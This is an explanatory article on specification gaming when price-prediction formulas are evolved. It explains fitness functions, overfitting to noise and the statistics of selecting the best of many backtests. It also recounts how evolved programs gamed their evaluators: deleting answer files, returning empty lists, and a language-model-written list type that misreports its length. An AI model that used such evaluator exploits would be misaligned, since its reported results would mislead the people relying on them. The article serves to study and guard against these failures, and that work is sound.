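# Specification gaming in evolved price-prediction models

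## How a price-prediction model is evolved, and what its score measures

An evolved price-prediction model is a formula or small program that a computer finds by trial and selection, rather than one derived from a theory of markets. The computer generates many random formulas, scores each one on past prices, favours the high scorers, alters and recombines them, and repeats. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, is the main way the designer specifies what the search should find. If a formula can score well on past prices without predicting future ones, the search may well find it. Computer scientists call this specification gaming. Price prediction is prone to it because most price movement is noise.

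### One search, step by step

The standard method is genetic programming, an evolutionary search whose candidates are programs or formulas. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) stresses that the process is random and can never guarantee results. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* (Koza and Poli) lists five things the user has to settle before a run: the inputs a formula may contain, the operations that may combine them, the fitness function, the settings of the run, and the rule for stopping. The inputs and operations determine which formulas are possible, and the fitness function is meant to specify "what the human wants".

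Suppose the inputs are a stock's latest closing price P, its average close over the last five days M5, its average over the last twenty days M20, and its close twenty days ago P20. The operations are those of ordinary arithmetic. One formula that the computer might assemble at random is (M5 − P) / P. Genetic programming stores it as a tree, with operations at the forks and inputs at the leaves:

```
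        ÷
       / \
      −   P
     / \
   M5   P
```

If a stock closed at 100, 102, 101, 99 and 98 on the last five days, its average is 100 and its latest price is 98, so the formula gives (100 − 98) / 98, or about +0.020. A stock trading above its recent average gets a negative number. The formula can be read as a forecast that prices will return to their recent average, but that interpretation comes afterwards, since the computer only drew some symbols.

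A run needs many such trees. The free software library gplearn starts with 1,000 by default and runs for 20 generations, according to its *API reference*. *AlphaPROBE* (2026) still uses gplearn as a baseline for evolving stock formulas. The computer scores all 1,000 trees on past data and then selects parents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this selection to a horse breeder mating the fastest horses.

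gplearn's *Introduction to GP* describes selection by tournament. The computer draws a handful of formulas at random, 20 by default, and the one with the best score becomes a parent. This is harsher than it sounds. A formula in the exact middle of the ranking wins a tournament only if the other 19 all score lower, which happens about once in 500,000 tries. The top formula wins every tournament it enters.

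Parents then produce offspring. In nine cases out of ten gplearn uses recombination, also called crossover, which replaces a random piece of one parent with a random piece of another. Suppose the second parent is (P − P20) / P20, the stock's return over twenty days. If its piece (P − P20) replaces the leaf M5 in the first formula, the child is ((P − P20) − P) / P, which simplifies to −P20 / P. That number is higher the more a stock has risen over twenty days, so the child predicts that price moves will continue, while the first formula predicted that they would reverse.

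Mutation changes a single parent. It may swap M5 for M20 or replace a whole branch with a random new one. It may also change the minus sign to a plus, giving (M5 + P) / P, which ranks stocks identically because it equals the old formula plus 2 for every stock. A small share of parents pass unchanged into the next generation, which replaces the old one. After 20 generations, the computer has run up to 20,000 trials, where a trial means scoring one candidate once, and it reports the best formula.

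Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, compress the loop into one line:

C(t+1) = Sel( C(t) ∪ V(C(t), M(t)), F̂(t) )

C(t) is the set of candidates at step t, V is the operation that makes new ones, M is whatever memory of earlier trials the system keeps, F̂ is the score, and Sel is the rule for choosing which candidates to keep. They argue that newer searches, including those in which a language model proposes the formulas, fit the same equation. Using a language model changes V but doesn't establish whether F̂ can be trusted.

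### Returns, correlations and simulated trades

A return is the proportional change in a price over a period. If the stock above closes at 99 the next day, its return is 99/98 − 1, about 1.0 percent.

To calculate a formula's information coefficient, the computer applies the formula to every stock on each past day and correlates the resulting scores with the stocks' later returns. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 would mean none. *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (2026) maximises the average of these daily correlations. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) uses returns over the next 20 days and ignores the sign of the average, so a formula that is reliably wrong scores as well as one that is reliably right. This is reasonable because an investor can reverse the wrong formula's predictions.

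A backtest simulates trading. It moves through the past day by day, buying the stocks that the formula ranks highest. It may also sell short those ranked lowest, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. It then adds up the profit. For each trade, it has to assume a price and a cost. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) gives the example of an asset that buyers will take at $99 and sellers offer at $101. Anyone who sells at once gets $99, which is 1 percent less than the midpoint price of $100. The gap between the buying and selling prices, called the spread, is in practice far smaller for large stocks, but a rule that trades daily pays for it about 250 times a year.

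The usual summary of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − riskless rate) / standard deviation of returns

The Sharpe ratio is usually stated per year. Edén Wallberg and Karolin report that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, returned an average of 10 percent a year between 2005 and 2025, with a standard deviation of 19 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 0.45. A backtest with a ratio of 2 would show more than four times the market's reward per unit of risk.

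### Search data and held-out data

All of these numbers are computed from past data, and it matters a great deal whether those are search data or held-out data. Search data are all the past data that the search may use to fit, score or choose candidates, including any "validation" period that someone consults when deciding which candidate to keep. Held-out data serve only to test the result. If a designer dislikes the held-out result and goes back to adjust the formula, the held-out data become search data.

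In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to separate the data used to choose a model from the data used to test it. They trained a language model on data up to June 2025 to forecast S&P 500 stock movements from company news, and chose among variants using the last two quarters of that year. They kept the results for January to July 2026 behind a software lock, fixed their analysis plan, and opened the lock once. The model's information coefficient was 0.065 in the final validation quarter and 0.020 on the 2026 data, too small to distinguish from zero with much confidence. Trading conditions that had reached Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on the validation quarters failed on the held-out months. The study did not use evolutionary search, but any method that chooses the best of many variants risks the same drop in performance on new data.

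Held-out data do not protect against look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the time of the prediction. In the running example, P is a closing price. A backtest that computes the formula from today's close and then buys at today's opening price uses a price that was not yet known when the market opened, and it makes the same error on data from 2026 as on data from 2025.

A score can also mislead without such a bug. Dehkordi and colleagues also tested commercial models on news published before 09:15, a quarter of an hour before the New York market opens. The models' readings had an information coefficient of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight move, from the previous close to the open, and about zero with the move after the open. Both figures are correct, but someone who reads the news at 09:15 cannot buy at the previous day's close, so only the second figure reflects what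 that reader could have earned.

### How faint the signal is

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) puts the average daily return of a stock index at roughly 0.05 percent and its standard deviation at 1 percent. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so a year of 252 trading days gives a standard error of about 0.063 percent, which is larger than the average itself. It takes about 1,600 trading days, more than six years, for the average to be two standard errors above zero. This is the easy case, because only one quantity is measured, and only once.

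Forecasts of individual price movements explain very little of the variation in returns. The information coefficient is a correlation, and its square is the share of variance that a linear forecast explains, so a coefficient of 0.065 corresponds to about 0.4 percent, and one of 0.020 to 0.04 percent. Over shorter horizons, a given method may have no predictive power. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested large pretrained forecasting networks using futures on two American stock indices, 5 to 120 minutes ahead. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat a forecast that the price would not change.

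A faint signal can still have value. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) forecast daily returns of American stocks with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its explained variance on later data was between −0.25 and −0.03 percent, which means its squared errors were slightly larger than those of a naive forecast, and it got the direction right about 51 percent of the time. Yet a portfolio that followed its rankings every day had Sharpe ratios of 5.7 to 6.7 before costs, because small advantages add up over many stocks and days while the errors partly cancel. With assumed costs of 0.4 percent, every model in the study's cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio. A fitness function based on squared error would reject this CatBoost model, but one based on Sharpe ratios before costs would rank it near the top.

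### Why selection acts on luck as well as skill

Yu and colleagues write the score of a formula α as a sum:

F̂(α) = F*(α) + ε(α)

or, in words, observed score = true predictive value + estimation error. The search has access only to the left-hand side. Every tournament compares sums, and a formula can win one by predicting well or by being lucky on the days in question.

The error can be large. The validation result of Dehkordi and colleagues, 0.065, was 3.6 times its standard error, which puts the standard error at about 0.018. Suppose a search scores two formulas with errors of that size. Formula A has a true information coefficient of 0.020 and an error of −0.010, so its score is 0.010. Formula B has no predictive value and an error of +0.025, so its score is 0.025, and B becomes a parent. If errors follow the normal distribution, then in a generation of a thousand formulas, about one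 in twelve of those with no predictive value will score at least as high as B.

Later generations do not remove the error. The offspring of B contain pieces of B, and the computer scores them on the same days, so the accident that raised B's score tends to raise theirs too. Scoring B again on the same data reproduces the error. For this reason, Yu and colleagues warn that richer formula languages and stronger methods of variation may amplify historical noise when the score is unreliable.

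In their notation the true value also depends on time, which makes a disappointing test harder to interpret. A formula may really have predicted returns in 2025 and stopped doing so in 2026. The fall from 0.065 to 0.020 is about two standard errors of the difference. Either luck in the validation quarter or a change in the market could explain it, and a single test period is not enough to tell which.

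### Three gaps between score and intention

Formula B did exactly what the fitness function rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a statement from the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition does not require an intent to cheat, so it can apply to a formula. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, not to the algorithm that optimises it, and add that a better algorithm may find an intricate way of meeting a slightly wrong objective that a weaker one would have missed.

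The causes they discuss include badly designed rewards and bugs in simulators. Lehman and colleagues likewise distinguish misspecified fitness functions from cases in which evolution exploited an unknown bug. Price prediction adds a cause that statisticians would call overfitting, in which the model matches chance patterns in the search data that do not recur elsewhere. This still fits the definition, because the literal objective was the best score on certain past days, while the intended outcome was prediction on other days.

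A score can thus part from its designer's intention in three ways:

1. The measure is wrong, so that even its exact value would not track what the designer wants, as when a score leaves out trading costs.
2. The simulation is faulty, and credits a formula with trades or knowledge that no trader could have had.
3. The measure is right but the data are too few, and luck decides much of the ranking.

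More data of the same kind would help only with the third. It would not add the missing costs or remove the look-ahead, and a held-out test that uses the same simulator and measure will repeat those errors.

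## Evolved programs that met the score and missed the task

Specification gaming is hard to recognise in price prediction because nobody knows how well a formula truly predicts. In other fields, researchers can often see that an evolved result is useless by looking at it. Lehman and colleagues asked people who run evolutionary searches for stories of surprising results, and published 32 first-hand anecdotes from 90 submissions. They chose the most striking ones, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often searches go wrong, but they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

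### A sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software. A user supplies the program and a set of tests. GenProg then evolves altered versions of the program, and the fitness of each version is the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed them by always returning an empty list.

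A list is in order if no number in it is larger than the next one, so an empty list counts as in order. The researchers also wanted the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but they had not written a test for that. Their check would have accepted 5, 5, 5 as a sorted version of 3, 1, 2. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and a human programmer would hardly need to be told to keep the same numbers.

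In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores appeared all at once. The researchers read the code and found that these programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran, and with the files missing, the test function gave it and all the others a perfect score.

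One bad candidate had spoiled the scoring for the entire population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a hack can also spread by inheritance, because a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the selection of parents and fill later generations with its descendants.

A third project limited each program's processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. In all three projects, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

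### Creatures that fell instead of jumping

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was high without jumping.

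Krcah therefore changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and got scores for jumping almost ten times as high as before, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they did not jump. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot up into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the fitness function counted the swing as a jump.

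The new measure was a fix for the old one, but it failed in a different way. William Punch had a similar experience when he worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

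### A landing with no force

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the equipment that stops aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the braking pressure on the drums. The goal was to stop the aircraft quickly and smoothly, and programs scored higher for putting less mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search because the problem was hard, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

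He could find no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. It stored the braking force in a number of limited size, and a value too large to store rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The evolved controllers produced a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which resulted in zero stress and a perfect score.

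Feldt's measure was reasonable, unlike the tests for the sorting program, but the simulator calculated it wrongly. He was lucky that the result looked too good to be true. An information coefficient of 0.5 would alarm anyone who forecasts stock returns, since genuine values are a few hundredths, but a fault that raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.03 would look like a real improvement.

### Mushrooms in alternating order

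Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how a neural network can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their networks controlled simulated creatures that met edible and poisonous objects, such as apples and mushrooms, and got a reward or a punishment for eating them. In every generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous. Evolution could not build the right answers into a network, so each network would have to learn them during its lifetime.

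The highest-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could hardly have been telling a mushroom from an apple. A closer analysis showed that the experiment always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore be right every time just by eating after poison and not eating after food, whatever the objects were. Ellefsen and his colleagues fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

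The weakness here was in the data, which contained a regular pattern that a program could use instead of the skill under study. The measure was sound, since the researchers did want correct choices, and the simulator had no bug like the one in Feldt's case. Past prices may contain such patterns too, and the researcher does not control the order of the prices.

### When a language model writes the mutations

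Searches that evolve general computer code are less restricted than gplearn, whose formulas cannot, for example, delete a file. Since 2025, many of these searches have used a language model to write the changes to the code.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model reads some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores them. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for most and improved several. The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

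One source of trouble was a verifier that checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

Georgiev and colleagues added checks to several problems. In one, they looked for seven cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. They required the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100, because nearly parallel cylinders might have scored well because of numerical inaccuracies. In another, about polygons formed by points in a plane, an arrangement scored minus infinity if two points were too close together or three formed too thin a triangle. A problem about points lying on lines needed a stricter rule, which also excludes some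 good solutions. The team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, since ordinary computer arithmetic is not exact enough to determine whether a point is on a line.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Specification gaming, usually called reward hacking in machine learning, was a frequent failure. One participant reported that the system had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length".

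This is easy to do in Python, the language of these programs. When Python's length function is given a list of a new type, it runs the type's own length method, which whoever defines the type can write. If the score is the number of items in a list, a list of ten items whose method returns 1,000 will score 1,000. AlphaEvolve does not let candidates alter the evaluation function, and this program did not alter it, but the evaluator relied on a number that the candidate had supplied.

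The study's interface let users run a test that took little compute in a closed environment before starting a full search, and a second AI agent scanned each set-up for known ways of gaming it. Users found the scan helpful, but the searches still produced hacks, and Bäuerle and colleagues call the evidence for such tools limited. One participant said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians mostly judged progress from the score chart and from pictures of the objects the programs had built, much as Krcah judged his creatures by watching them fall.

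*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a case much like GenProg's empty list. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and when storage is limited, an eviction policy decides which to drop. The study evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each policy was meant to return a short list of the items to keep. Two evolved programs lacked the step that cuts the list to size, so they returned every item and lost no information. The evaluator didn't check the list's length. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and reran the evaluation. They discarded a later program that exploited another unenforced rule.

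*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports two different failures from work with one search system, AlphaEvolve. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model, in this case Google's Gemini, while it processes a request. AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 probe designs.

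The validation error fell sharply early in the run, and Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the drop was luck. A probe's training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and some seeds happen to give better results on a particular score. A mediocre design with a lucky seed could therefore outscore a better design. On test data, the best evolved design had an error of 2.53 percent, against 3.53 percent for the starting design. The improvement was real but smaller than they had expected from the validation scores. Their remedy was to train each design with several seeds during scoring.

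The other failure came from a companion search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. Some early runs favoured prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, because the score counted a missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by counting a missing response as a failure. A backtest can contain the same error if it drops a stock from the record when its price history ends, because a bankrupt company's final loss then disappears from the score.

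All these searches selected programs by the number the evaluator returned. Bérczi (2026), writing as a mathematician in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, notes that whether an AlphaEvolve result is correct cannot be separated from how the user specified the score.

### Is fitting noise the same kind of failure?

Kramár and colleagues treat noise and reward hacking as separate problems. Bäuerle and colleagues put them under one heading, "Meaningless Progress", which covers both programs that trick the evaluator and scores that rise gradually by chance. The disagreement matters for price prediction, where chance causes much of the problem. Formula B from the earlier example had no predictive value but got a lucky score, and it is not obvious that it belongs in the same category as a program that deletes the answers.

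The usual framework for this question is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting on a metric can break its connection with the goal. The table groups examples from evolutionary search under these four categories by analogy.

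| Kind | How the metric and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric equals the goal plus noise, so high scores tend to contain lucky noise | Formula B |
| Extremal | The two go together in the ordinary range but not at extreme values | Krcah's pole creatures, Feldt's braking force |
| Causal | An action changes the metric without the matching change in the goal | The deleted answer files |
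| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals exploits the metric | People who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The extremal cases fit well. The height of a creature's lowest block is a fair measure of a jump if the creature is squat, but not if it is mostly pole. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. Feldt's simulator had the same defect with large forces.

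The deleted files fit Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme less well. In that scheme, the person using the metric manipulates it, and their example is a teacher who changes the grades. In GenProg, a candidate program did the manipulating. Calling this adversarial is questionable because a program produced by blind mutation has no goals of its own. The redefined list is harder to classify because a language model wrote it after reading a description of the task.

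**The case for keeping noise out.** Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of DeepMind's definition of specification gaming, maintains a public list of examples, which had 30 entries when she posted it in April 2018. She includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. Formula B looks like a poor solution, since it used no loophole and a reader would find nothing improper in it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* similarly objects that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that any definition that includes it becomes very broad. "Specification gaming" would not be a very useful term if it covered every disappointing forecast.

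B can be counted as specification gaming because it met the literal objective and missed the intended outcome, and DeepMind's definition requires nothing more. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as the most fundamental of the four, and as one that "cannot be avoided" when the metric is inexact. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) states that overfitting can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law. It analyses the earlier equation for a formula's score in different notation, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them.

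It seems better to count overfitting as specification gaming, and to treat the literal objective as the calculation the computer actually performs. B satisfied that objective completely, because it had a high information coefficient on the days in the search data. The narrower view, which excludes overfitting, has to treat the objective as a high true coefficient. B's true coefficient was zero, and the search data gave a false reading. But the same view would exclude Feldt's aircraft controllers, whose objective was low force, because the true force was enormous and the simulator gave a false reading. Hardly anyone would want a definition of specification gaming that leaves them out.

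Still, B differs from the aircraft in that it would probably lose its score if the same evaluator tested it again on fresh data, since the accident that produced the score is unlikely to recur. The empty list would pass on any new set of numbers, the pole creature would still score well by falling over, and Feldt's overflow would return whenever the force was large enough.

The mushroom case lies between B and the aircraft. Like an overfitted formula, the networks relied on a pattern in the data that had nothing to do with telling food from poison. But the pattern came from the experimental procedure rather than from chance, so the networks would have kept their perfect scores on a thousand new objects, provided that food and poison still alternated. They failed only when the researchers changed the procedure. Held-out data would have exposed them only if somebody had collected it without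 alternating food and poison.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a recent case that is also hard to classify. It evolved harnesses, the software that organises how a language model works on a task, for writing secure code. In one search, the reported score was perfect on the 30 search tasks, compared with 46.7 out of 100 for the original harness. *Harmony Harness* calls the perfect score an artifact. The evolved pieces were right often enough on those tasks for the search to accept them, but their structure prevented them from working elsewhere.

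Prices can contain patterns like the one in the mushroom example. Consider again the asset that buyers bid $99 for and sellers offer at $101. Trades happen at both prices, so the last recorded price bounces between them even if the asset's value never changes. After a trade at $99, the next recorded price is more likely to be higher than lower. A formula that forecasts reversals, such as (M5 − P) / P, would score better because of this bounce. It would gain as much on held-out data, because the bounce is always present in prices recorded this way. Nobody could earn the forecast profit, because trading on it means paying the spread.

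The mathematics gives another reason to distinguish kinds of error within the wider definition. Suppose that the true information coefficients of the formulas in a search follow a normal distribution around zero with variance V, and that the errors are independent of them and normal with variance E. Then the expected true value of a formula that scores m is

m × V / (V + E)

If we assume for illustration that the true values have a standard deviation of 0.010, the errors' standard deviation of 0.018 gives a fraction of about 0.24. A formula that scores 0.065 then has an expected true value of about 0.015, and one that scores 0.030 has about 0.007. Both scores are far too high, but the formula with the higher score is still the better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the regressional kind the easiest to beat because one can discount the score by Bayes' rule, as the fraction does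 here. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows V.

This comfort depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are much more common than huge merits, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and a higher score tends to mean a worse candidate. Hacks can produce errors of this sort. Most candidates in a search may have accurate scores, but one with an impossibly high score is probably broken, and the search will select it.

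So overfitting is specification gaming in the wider sense, but it needs a different fix. Counting a missing response as a failure would address the jailbreak prompts but would not make the probe scores less noisy. Kramár and colleagues could reduce that noise by training the same design again from another seed, though more seeds would not have helped with the jailbreak prompts, since an overlong prompt can crash the server on every attempt. Someone who evolves price formulas has no equivalent way to reduce noise, because the 2025 market cannot be rerun.

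## Searching pure noise: how selection alone produces a high score

If a thousand trading rules all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, a search will still keep the one with the best backtest. That rule's score depends mainly on how many years of prices the search uses and how many rules it tries, and basic probability theory is enough to calculate it.

### The best of many worthless rules

Start with a single rule. Let its yearly returns above the riskless rate have a standard deviation of σ, and let each day's return be independent of the last. Over T years, the measured average return has a standard error of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides that average by σ, so its own standard error is about

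1/√T

With five years of data, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is 1/√5, or about 0.45. About one worthless rule in forty will therefore have a Sharpe ratio above 0.88 over those five years, nearly twice that of the S&P 500 fund in the earlier example.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use a slightly more exact variance, (1 + SR²/2q)/T, where SR is the true ratio and q is the number of returns per year. The extra term, SR²/2q, is tiny for daily data. It is zero for a worthless rule, whose true ratio is zero, so switching from monthly to daily prices does not make that rule's score less noisy.

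Now take N rules and measure their scores in standard errors, so that each score X is a draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let M be the largest. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ E[exp(tX₁)] + … + E[exp(tX_N)] = N × exp(t²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so its average is at least its value at the average. The second holds because exp(tM) is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. The last step is a standard property of normal draws. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), which leaves

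E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N)

The expected best score grows slowly, at roughly this rate. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41 percent.

The bound is somewhat too high for practical use. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use a closer approximation with two terms:

E[M] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of normal draws fall. For 1,000 trials, the first Z⁻¹ is 3.09, the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, and the second is 3.38, the level that one draw in 2,718 exceeds. The largest of many normal draws roughly follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve whose average here is 3.26, 58 percent of the way from 3.09 to 3.38. Multiplying by the standard error of 0.45 gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5.

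| Independent trials | Upper bound, five years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 1.46 |
| 25,000 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

The true value behind every entry in this table is zero. A default gplearn run has up to 20,000 trials, so its result would be close to the last row if its formulas were unrelated to one another.

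The deflation threshold is the best score expected from luck alone. It equals the two-term formula multiplied by the spread of the trials' scores. Dehkordi and colleagues calculated it for the trading strategies they tested on 139 days of 2026. They had recorded 545 trials by then, and the threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, far above the score of any of their strategies. With so little history, even an excellent strategy could not have been distinguished from a lucky one.

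A search on pure noise beats the threshold about 43 percent of the time, because the threshold is an average. With 1,000 trials and five years of data, luck alone produces a score above 1.74 one time in twenty. Bailey and López de Prado therefore convert the distance between a score and the threshold into a probability, adjusting for returns that are skewed or prone to extremes. Others accept a strategy only if it beats the threshold, which they check either after the search, as in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), or during it, as in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026).

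### How much history a search needs

Bailey and colleagues turn the formula around and ask how many years of data are needed before luck alone is expected to reach no more than some score S. They call the answer the minimum backtest length:

minimum length in years ≈ (E[M] / S)² < 2 ln N / S²

To keep the best Sharpe ratio expected from pure noise at or below 1, a researcher can run only 7 independent trials on two years of data, or 45 on five years. Running 25,000 trials would require nearly 17 years of data. Bailey and colleagues describe this minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest may still mislead.

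They also demonstrate a careless search, using 1,000 days of prices generated as a random walk, in which past prices hold no information about future moves. They searched for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of entry day, number of days to hold, loss at which to exit, and whether to buy or sell short. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1 percent that its true ratio was below zero. That test is correct for a rule chosen in advance, but this rule was chosen because it scored highest of the 8,800.

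The same paper compares unreported trials to an old fraud. A manager e-mails a forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month he drops those who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts. They can't judge his record without knowing how many people he started with. An evolutionary search program can at least count its own trials, but the total should also include earlier runs that its designer abandoned.

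If returns are independent, a rule that won by luck has an expected future return of zero before costs. Bailey and colleagues found a worse result when they made gains in one period tend to reverse in the next. The rules that did best in the first half of the data then did worst in the second, so choosing the winner was worse than choosing at random.

### When some candidates have a little skill

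Markets are perhaps not pure noise, and some formulas may predict slightly better than others. The fraction used earlier to discount information coefficients applies to Sharpe ratios too, and its derivation is short. Write a candidate's score as S = θ + ε, where θ is its true Sharpe ratio and ε is the error, with the same assumptions as before. The best estimate of θ from S is then a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of θ and S divided by the variance of S. The error has nothing to do with θ, so the covariance is just σ²(true), the variance of the true ratios, while the variance of S is the sum of both variances. Hence

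expected θ = S × σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

If the true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their estimates have a standard error of 0.45, the shrinkage factor is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2025), or 0.047. A winner that scores 1.5 then has an expected true ratio of 0.07.

The highest score among 1,000 such candidates should also be about 1.5. The most skilful candidate probably has a true ratio of about 0.3, but it is hard to tell from the scores which one it is.

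A larger search helps less than more data would. With 25,000 candidates, the winner's expected score rises from 1.5 to 1.9, but its expected true ratio rises only from 0.07 to 0.09. With 1,000 candidates and twenty years of data, the winner scores only 0.8, but its expected true ratio is 0.13. Comparing the two searches by their best scores would therefore lead someone to choose the wrong one. But with twenty years of data, a formula that worked in the first ten years may have since stopped working.

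*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for decisions of every kind. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of several will on average be too high, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85.

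The problem is smaller if the options' true values differ. The original paper understated how much of it remains because of a simulation error, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. When the true values are 0.2 standard errors apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.84, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 42 percent of the time, against 33 percent for a blind choice. When they are three standard errors apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time. The formulas in the example above are much closer to the first case.

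*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to rank options by their discounted values instead of their raw estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the average disappointment is then zero. Discounting doesn't change the order of candidates if their scores are equally noisy, but it can if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if one rule scores 1.5 on two years of data and another scores 1.0 on ten years, a true spread of 0.1 gives the first an expected true ratio of 0.03 and the second 0.09, so the rule with the lower score is the better choice.

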